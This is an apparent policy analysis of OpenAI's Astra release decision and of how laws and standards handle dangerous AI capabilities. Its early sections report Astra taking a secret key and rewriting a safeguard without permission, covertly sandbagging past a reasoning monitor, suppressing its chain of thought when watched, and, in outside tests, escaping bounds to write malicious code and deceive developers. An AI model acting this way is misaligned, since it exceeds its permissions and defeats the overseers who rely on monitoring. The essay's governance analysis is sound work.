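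The test with off-limits systems was a response to the Hugging Face breach. Staff took some of the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the breach and planted an easier target in the surrounding software, where a model could steal the answer. Sol tried to reach these targets in 56 percent of runs (55.4 percent in the system card). Astra never did, and it solved the real task 1.3 percent of the time. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test but had penalised cheating in other tasks, so the result suggests the training carried over. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures did not show that Astra would respect limits everywhere.

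The simulated coding tasks show some of the failures that remained. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that was blocking an unreviewed change from going live. Such cases were rare, at about one in 1,600 tasks, but a widely used model will do millions.

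OpenAI described a monitoring system meant to catch what training misses. Its first stage checks the model's internal signals at every token, or small piece of text, that the model writes. Anything suspicious goes to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

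Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke out in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all internal use with tools and added a similar system to the public product.

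OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security, and that they would be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately intended. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

### A model that is harder to monitor

The most worrying results in the system card concern Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Monitors rely on this reasoning to detect bad intentions, so a model that can control what it writes there is a problem. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these rules 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in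 its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

Astra could also use this control to hide sandbagging. OpenAI told it to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge without letting a monitor notice. A monitor that could read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

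This makes some of the capability results less certain. OpenAI's finding that Astra was below the High level for automated research depends partly on the model not having sandbagged. The hacking result does not have this problem, because Astra did well enough to cross the threshold. The tests show that Astra can hide sandbagging when told to, but not that it does so without being told.

In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. Monitors with access to everything did well in most of the other tests, but Astra sometimes evaded them, and in some sabotage tests it avoided setting off the highest-priority alert in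 OpenAI's own system.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that a model's alignment matters more than monitoring and that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The same trend could undermine both defences, because a model that recognises tests can make its alignment look better, and a model that controls its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. This promise is a conditional rule, but OpenAI did not state the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when a future model reaches it.

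### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got much less reassuring results than OpenAI had with its planted targets. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code for outside software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did this in two of 500 runs.

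The two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had planted two services inside its test environment, while AISI's test appeared to give the model access to the whole internet. A developer that had run only OpenAI's test would have reported a failure rate of zero.

AISI cautioned that the other systems were all simulated and that Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly decided that real systems were simulated, so AISI could not dismiss the behaviour and began follow-up experiments. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

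AISI also confirmed that Astra had become better at the skills a model would need to evade monitoring. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take less than four minutes, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. AISI did not have time to complete its tests of monitoring in longer tasks and made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice.

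Apollo had access to the model for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. At the highest reasoning effort, about half of Astra's samples included a mention that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests, including the 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The outside tests improved the public record but were a poor basis for a release decision. Two of the testers ran short of time, and the most serious result was still under investigation when OpenAI released the model. A rule that requires outside testing should also set a minimum testing period and define what happens to the release date if a tester finds something it cannot yet explain.

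### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards during development for a model that has reached the Critical level or that the company forecasts will reach it. Once a model is Critical for hacking, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard".

OpenAI did well on the first requirement. It began adding controls as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level, without waiting for a final decision, and accepted delays and higher computing costs. Its system card describes encrypting copies of the model, requiring an alignment test before staff could use it, and limiting internal use at first. Workloads that did not comply stayed paused.

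The second requirement is harder to reconcile with what happened. The framework contained no standard for the Critical level. Its security controls and its examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment were all for the High level. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it already had a model that might be Critical when it announced on 18 August that the framework would change. It therefore had to decide what to require while a nearly finished product was waiting, which writing a rule in advance is supposed to prevent.

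OpenAI also did not halt all development. It paused some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that a complete halt would also have stopped the work needed to make Astra safe, which is a good reason for a rule to exempt such work. It could also argue that the duty to halt did not begin until 1 September, when it formally designated the model as Critical, and that its new requirements were in place by then. That argument is much less attractive, because if the duty begins only with a formal finding, a company can avoid halting by finishing its safeguards before it makes the finding. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before the designation.

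OpenAI has publicly described many of its new controls. It may also have written a full Critical standard internally, but it has not published one that an outsider could use to check whether Astra passed. The test for release was still whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI did not state what level of assurance this required.

The company made that judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal safeguards report, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, leadership can act without the group's participation, but the board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI published only a summary of the safeguards report, partly because the full version could help attackers.

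The staffing behind these decisions is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the first Critical finding. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but it explains how the company meets legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It offered initial guidelines and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier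 model training environment* described stronger containment, which the company had tested by having its own best models try to break out. These are substantial changes in practice, but the standard for the next Critical model will remain undefined until OpenAI writes them into its framework.

### Two comparisons with Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025, when it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It released the model with level 3 safeguards as a precaution. Both companies acted without waiting for proof that a threshold had been crossed.

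The main difference is that Anthropic already had a written standard. It had revised its level 3 requirements seven months earlier and had the safeguards ready at launch, so it did not need a public hold. Its preparation was still imperfect, since it narrowed the security standard the month of the launch. Anthropic's case was also easier, because level 3 is closer to OpenAI's High level than to Critical. OpenAI had likewise prepared for the High level in biology, and announced its plans in June 2025 as its models approached that level. Neither company had a finished standard for its most dangerous level. Anthropic gave up defining fixed levels for future models in February 2026, six months before OpenAI needed a standard for Astra.

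Anthropic's Mythos models are more comparable in capability, since they are also skilled at hacking. But because Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, neither that skill nor the break-ins during testing would have triggered a hold. Anthropic could also relax the cyber safeguards on its released models without breaching a limit it had set in advance. OpenAI's rule at least forced the company to say publicly that Astra had crossed a preset threshold.

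Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about its argument that the risk from misalignment was low. It published its safety case for Mythos 5 and let METR criticise it publicly. OpenAI published detailed test results for Astra and let outside testers report their findings, but it kept private the full report on which it based its release decision.

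## Putting the rule into laws and formal standards

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards against a standard it had not published, and its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree. A law or formal standard could change that, depending on whether it names dangerous capabilities, requires a test before release, specifies who runs the test, specifies safeguards, and gives anyone the power to stop a release.

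The table starts with enacted laws, namely the European Union's AI Act (read together with the safety chapter of its code of practice) and state laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The proposals that follow are a draft under negotiation in the US Senate, Anthropic's draft bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, and two California bills, AB 1 and SB 27. The last two rows cover ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and draft guidance from NIST on preventing misuse.

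| Instrument | Names capabilities? | Test before release, and by whom? | Specifies safeguards? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code** (in force) | Four areas of risk | Yes, by the company, normally with outside evaluators | Gives examples, and the company chooses | The company must hold back a model that exceeds its own limit. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw one |
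| **California, New York, Illinois** (enacted) | Yes, broadly | As the company's own framework provides | No | Not on safety grounds |
| **New York's original act** (amended) | Yes, broadly | By the company, under a published protocol | Required them without listing them | Banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk |
| **Senate draft** (talks stalled) | Catastrophic risks, details unsettled | In dispute | Reasonable precautions | The government, subject to the courts |
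| **Anthropic's draft** (a company proposal) | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | By evaluators, who would need no licence | None reported | The government, if it convinces a court |
| **AI Threat Prevention Act** (a nonprofit's proposal) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evading control | Yes, by independent testers | None in its summary | Bans the most dangerous systems |
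| **California AB 1** (introduced) | Yes, including self-improvement | Yes, by the company, with state-assigned evaluators inside it | Adds duties to the company's framework | A state office, in an emergency |
| **California SB 27** (introduced) | Automated AI research | Evaluators check reports on computing power | A minimum share of computing for reducing risk | A state office could limit deployment |
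| **ISO/IEC 42001** (published) | No | No | Management procedures | No |
| **NIST misuse guidance** (draft) | As examples | Recommended, by the developer | Gives examples | No |

### Europe's rule and its missing number

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. But the Act does not specify a level of capability at which the developer must delay release.

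The if-then structure comes from the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company defines measurable levels of each risk, decides which it will accept, and allows a safety margin. If tests show an unacceptable risk, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, usually by the day of release.

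The code's list of risks is fixed, so OpenAI, as a signatory, still has to assess manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to show that they comply in some other way.

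Each company sets its own limit, so the code depends on an authority that can challenge limits that are too lax. The Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require more safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

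The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, though, and enforcement has been slow so far. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. That report came four and a half months after the disclosure, while Astra went from first doubts to public release in 27 days. The Commission's powers were new, which excuses part of the delay. But an authority working at this pace can end or punish a dangerous release much more easily than it can prevent one, and it cannot recall published weights.

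The investigations may also be limited by the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers the hacking tests, according to The Next Web. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It could cover OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to release. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because the public was already using that model when it took part in the breach. If the exemption covers both, the Act has the same gap as any other rule that applies only from public release.

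### Three states choose disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature described that bill's successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois then adopted laws based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

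The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. All three laws use the same idea of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

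This definition may not cover a model that only helps with a hacking attack directed by a person, because the model is arguably acting under human oversight. OpenAI's High threshold would cover the same model if it removed bottlenecks to scaling up attacks.

Another part of the definition is stricter than many company policies. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, excludes information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore exclude information that is also in a textbook, but not information whose only other source is a competitor's chatbot. This prevents five developers from each claiming zero marginal risk because the others' models already provide the same information.

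The laws leave each large developer to decide when a capability becomes too dangerous. The developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release. If its framework doesn't require it to withhold a dangerous model, the developer could report a serious risk and release the model the same day.

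If the framework does contain a hold, the hold becomes legally binding, because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework. California's law imposes the same duty, and it was in force when OpenAI was deciding how much of Astra's development to halt. The argument over whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework could become a legal one if that document counts as part of the framework the law requires. OpenAI's vague wording would then help its case.

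This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. Under the Illinois text, a developer can change its framework without anyone's consent if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company lawyer reviewing the next version will prefer "may delay deployment" to "will delay deployment", because a commitment worded with "may" is hard to break.

The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and a summary by Carahsoft show. If releasing a model a month early brought in an extra $300 million, a $1 million fine would equal a third of one percent of that gain.

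Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition leaves out some of the most useful warnings. In the Illinois text, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. By the time anyone is hurt, the thief may have had the model for months. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported injuries and began inside a test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of AB 1, says it is unclear whether that breach or any other incident of the past year met California's reporting threshold.

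Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such state mandate. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but cannot block a model.

### The ban that New York removed

New York's original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came much closer to a conditional deployment rule. It barred large developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul had signed it on the condition that it would later be changed, and the amended act she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. According to Cooley, the amendments also dropped a requirement for yearly audits and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

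Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, who called the original duty to put safeguards in place before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Suppose a developer's tests suggest its model could guide a novice through making a weapon, and its filter is not ready. Under the original act, releasing the model would probably have been illegal regardless of the company's own policy. Under the amended act, the state would need to find a breach of the company's framework, a false statement or a missing report.

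A serious weakness of the original ban was that it set no capability threshold or standard for the tests. A court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, possibly after an attack. A developer that estimated a 1 percent chance of critical harm could not have known in advance whether it was allowed to go ahead. A conditional deployment rule is supposed to settle that question before the model exists.

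The amended act did add one condition on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement, which covers such things as its addresses and certain owners. The Illinois text has a similar provision. A company that has filed and paid can therefore lawfully operate a model in New York even if the model's filter is missing. Legislators who wanted to hold back release on safety grounds could add a safety report to the required filing.

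### Who would have to go to court

In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal bill for the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block models it judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

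The senators had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. On 8 December, White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* still described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

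Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that federal courts would be involved in any decision to block a release. If the government can block a model by itself and the company has to sue, the hold normally stays in place while a judge considers the case. But if the government has to persuade a judge first, the company may be able to release the model in the meantime. In Stan's account, the company would bring the challenge, which is the safer arrangement.

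Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The Next Web reported that the government would have to prove this to a court, and that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

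The numbers in Anthropic's test are close to those in the state laws, but the word "imminent" makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose a model gives a novice a 10 percent chance of making a catastrophic weapon. With one serious attempt every ten years, the chance of a successful attack is about 1 percent a year. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. But a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent, because no attacker has started and the project would take six months. A capability threshold would apply to this model before release, while Anthropic's test, read literally, might not apply until someone was about to use it.

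The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a stricter proposal on 4 December. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. A ban is easier to state than a rule that withholds release until safeguards are in place, but it gives developers no reason to build safeguards for a banned system.

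*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. The pause would lift when the regulator was ready, so a developer with a harmless model would wait as long as one with a dangerous model. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violated the pause or the ban.

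### California's second attempt

Newsom has moved back towards the ideas he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 7 December, legislators introduced several bills that go further. The legislature has not yet considered them, and its main work for the session starts on 4 January 2027.

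AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. These could include orders to stop training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Developers would have to report incidents like the summer's break-ins within 24 hours.

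The bill's timing is right, since the assessment comes before internal use and officials can act on what they learn. But according to Bauer-Kahan's summary, a developer would need to complete an assessment, not obtain approval. The emergency powers would help with a model that had already escaped a test, but might not help with one that could merely guide a novice, unless officials treated that capability itself as an emergency. If legislators want a conditional deployment rule, they will have to add that a bad assessment delays release.

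SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

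The power to delay internal use is a form of conditional deployment rule, because it depends on what a model can do and applies where the danger first arises. The computing cap is different, because it limits research only as a share of a company's computing. If the state set the cap at 40 percent, a company that doubled its total computing could also double the computing it uses for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills but expects "very good objections" to SB 27. He reports that one OpenAI employee who liked AB 1 had doubts about capping research as a fraction of computing. Another bill in the package, SB 11, would impose what KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

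### What the standards bodies have written

Legislators who do not want to write tests could refer to a formal standard, but the existing ones mostly govern how a company manages its work. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems, and a certification body can confirm that it does. ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks.

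Such a standard lets each developer decide how dangerous a model may be. One developer might refuse to release a model that answers more than one in 1,000 restricted questions about weapons, while another might accept one in two. Both could earn the certificate if they document their limits, measure their models and review the results.

A bicycle helmet standard, by contrast, specifies how far to drop the helmet, onto what surface, and how much force may reach the head inside. The result doesn't depend on how well the manufacturer is run. An equivalent standard for AI would have to specify the test, how hard testers must try to elicit dangerous capabilities, and the pass mark. xAI's limit of one in 20 restricted questions answered has this form, although it is far too lenient.

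In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts one of these standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements, which gives the standard more force than ISO's. But the Commission requested the standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not for the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. The work also missed its original 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was for quality management, which is again about process. For general-purpose models, companies can rely on the code of practice until a suitable standard exists.

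NIST's main document, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is also a voluntary guide to process. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, last revised in January 2025, is closer to a conditional deployment rule. It recommends that developers estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, measure the risk of misuse, and manage that risk before deploying the model. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. In January 2026 NIST published another draft, on how to run and report automated benchmark tests.

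Nobody has written the pass mark, for good reasons. Experts who disagree about how dangerous a model is can more easily agree that its developer should keep records than agree on a pass mark. A committee might also need three years to write a standard, and a capability that doubled every four months would grow 512-fold in that time. Publishing the test creates a further problem. Designing a helmet to pass a published drop test probably makes the helmet better, but training a model to pass a published alignment test may only make its misbehaviour harder to find.

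Standards bodies could standardise the test method and leave the threshold to a regulator that can change it quickly. The standard could specify how many volunteers a trial needs, what confidence level it must reach, how hard testers must try to elicit the capability, and what they must report. The regulator could publish the threshold and revise it every six months. The Illinois text already provides a way to bring in such a standard, because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

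### The case for a binding rule and the case against

The main argument for a binding rule is that a company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government rather than companies should set them. A law would also treat competitors equally. White quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as saying that companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind".

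But equal treatment depends on the penalty. A company can pay a $1 million fine and still profit from the release, so the state laws only partly solve the competition problem. Giving a regulator the power to hold a release would work better than a larger fine, because a fine comes after the release and cannot undo a catastrophe.

The most serious objection is that legislators would write the wrong rule. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late leaves society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence for later laws while letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions.

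Anthropic's record supports the worry. A 2023 statute that copied the company's first thresholds would have required extra safeguards at a level of autonomous replication ability that Anthropic later decided did not justify them. Anthropic could correct its threshold in an afternoon, but a legislature might have needed a year. Fixed computing thresholds have the same problem. AB 1 would lower California's threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz, little more than a year after the state adopted the higher figure.

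But this is mainly an argument against putting numbers in statutes. A legislature can name the capabilities, create the hold and decide who bears the burden of proof, then let a regulator set the thresholds. Those broad choices have held up much better than the numbers. Waiting for more evidence also made more sense before 2026, because nobody had yet seen models break into other companies' systems. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

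A regulator that sets thresholds needs people who understand them. California and Illinois have given the job to emergency-management agencies, and New York to its financial regulator, which at least has experience with cybersecurity. These agencies compete with AI companies for staff. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

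Britain's AI Security Institute offers some evidence that a government can build this expertise. It found a problem in Astra that OpenAI's test with planted targets had missed, but it depended on OpenAI for access and ran short of time. A regulator with similar staff, a legal right to access, and enough time would be a much stronger check. Until a state has such staff, relying on outside testers would be wiser than asking an emergency office to interpret a virology trial.

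Small developers have a reasonable complaint about cost. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue but 9.5 percent for one with $20 million. Legislators have responded by reserving the heaviest duties for large companies. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the new California bills a gift to the leading labs anyway, and answers that those labs are the ones the bills would restrict.

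The exemptions create a different risk, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need further legislation. A revenue test also misses a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. AB 1 would fix this by defining large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. For small companies that do reach a dangerous capability, it would be better for the government to pay for the test than to waive it.

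The hardest objection to answer is that companies write their own tests, even under binding laws. The state laws let each developer choose its thresholds, the EU's code lets each signatory choose its acceptable level of risk, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that would regulate its own conduct. This is partly unavoidable, because the companies have the models and most of the people who know how to test them, so a government that ignored their work would write worse tests.

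Companies do not need to set the pass mark as well, though. A developer may well know best how to measure a novice's chance of making a weapon, since that is a technical question. But whether the public should accept a 10 percent chance or a 1 percent chance affects other people's safety, and a company that earns money from the release is badly placed to decide it. No law enacted so far takes that decision away from the developer in advance.

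## Checking whether the rule was followed

No law yet sets in advance the test results a model needs for release, so outsiders can usually check only whether a developer followed its own rule. An auditor, board member or reporter can start with the published rule, the released model, and the dates on which the developer tested and released it.

### Six records to ask for

1. **The threshold in force on the test date.** Ask for the dated text and compare it with the version in force at release. Anthropic keeps its old versions online, which is useful because it issued five between February and July 2026. A model that it tested in March and released in June would have spanned four of them. If a company cannot produce the old text, nobody can tell whether it moved the threshold.

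2. **The test plan and elicitation effort.** The plan should predate the results and identify the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts, and whether testers removed its refusals. A plan written afterwards suggests that someone chose the standard to fit the scores. Missing details suggest weak elicitation, which can greatly understate a model's ability. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of single attempts would solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low, and began tracking such gaps.

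3. **The raw results.** Ask for every run, including those the testers discarded, with transcripts. Astra's score on one biology test was either 63 or 90 percent, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. Missing runs suggest selective reporting. Without transcripts, a checker cannot tell whether a model failed, refused or hit a software error.

4. **The safeguard tests.** These should show how many people attacked the model, for how long and what they got, and whether customers use the same filters that the testers attacked. If the company has only a block rate, it probably doesn't know how a determined attacker would do.

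5. **The decision and any dissent.** Find out who decided, when, on what evidence and over whose objections. At Anthropic, staff look for weaknesses in each draft risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy receive their comments before approving it. If a company has no record of dissent on a difficult case, it may not have asked the people most likely to object. A decision dated after the company announced the launch suggests that the review was a formality.

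6. **Later changes.** These include model updates, weakened filters, new jailbreaks, incidents and revisions of the rule itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the company consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. But OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models often could use that exception repeatedly, so a missing update may mean that nothing changed or that nobody looked.

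A board member can demand all six records, while an auditor gets whatever the contract or the law allows. A reporter may get only the published rule and a summary of the tests, but can still compare their dates. California's SB 53 helps a little because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it requires a developer's framework to also cover extensive internal use, and the developer must periodically send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from that use.

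### Rules that change just before they apply

A change that took effect on 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by Anthropic's level 3 security standard, and the company released Claude Opus 4 later that month. Anthropic called the change minor and published the new wording and its reasons, so outsiders could at least notice the timing and judge the argument.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, the month before it published a risk report that had to apply it. It explained the change in its changelog but did not say there whether any existing model would have crossed the old threshold. Auditors should ask this whenever a threshold changes during or shortly before an assessment.

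A company can also change what a rule requires without rewriting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it placed at the High level for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required.

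OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it said the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who also criticised Anthropic's account of its break-ins, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

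OpenAI's interpretation may be what the drafters intended, but the company published it with the first model that would benefit from it. The release then depended on ruling out an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. A rule could prevent this by applying each clarification only to models whose testing begins after the company publishes it.

### Tests of the wrong version

A developer may keep training a model after the main safety tests. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI commonly tested earlier versions, called checkpoints, instead of the final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released.

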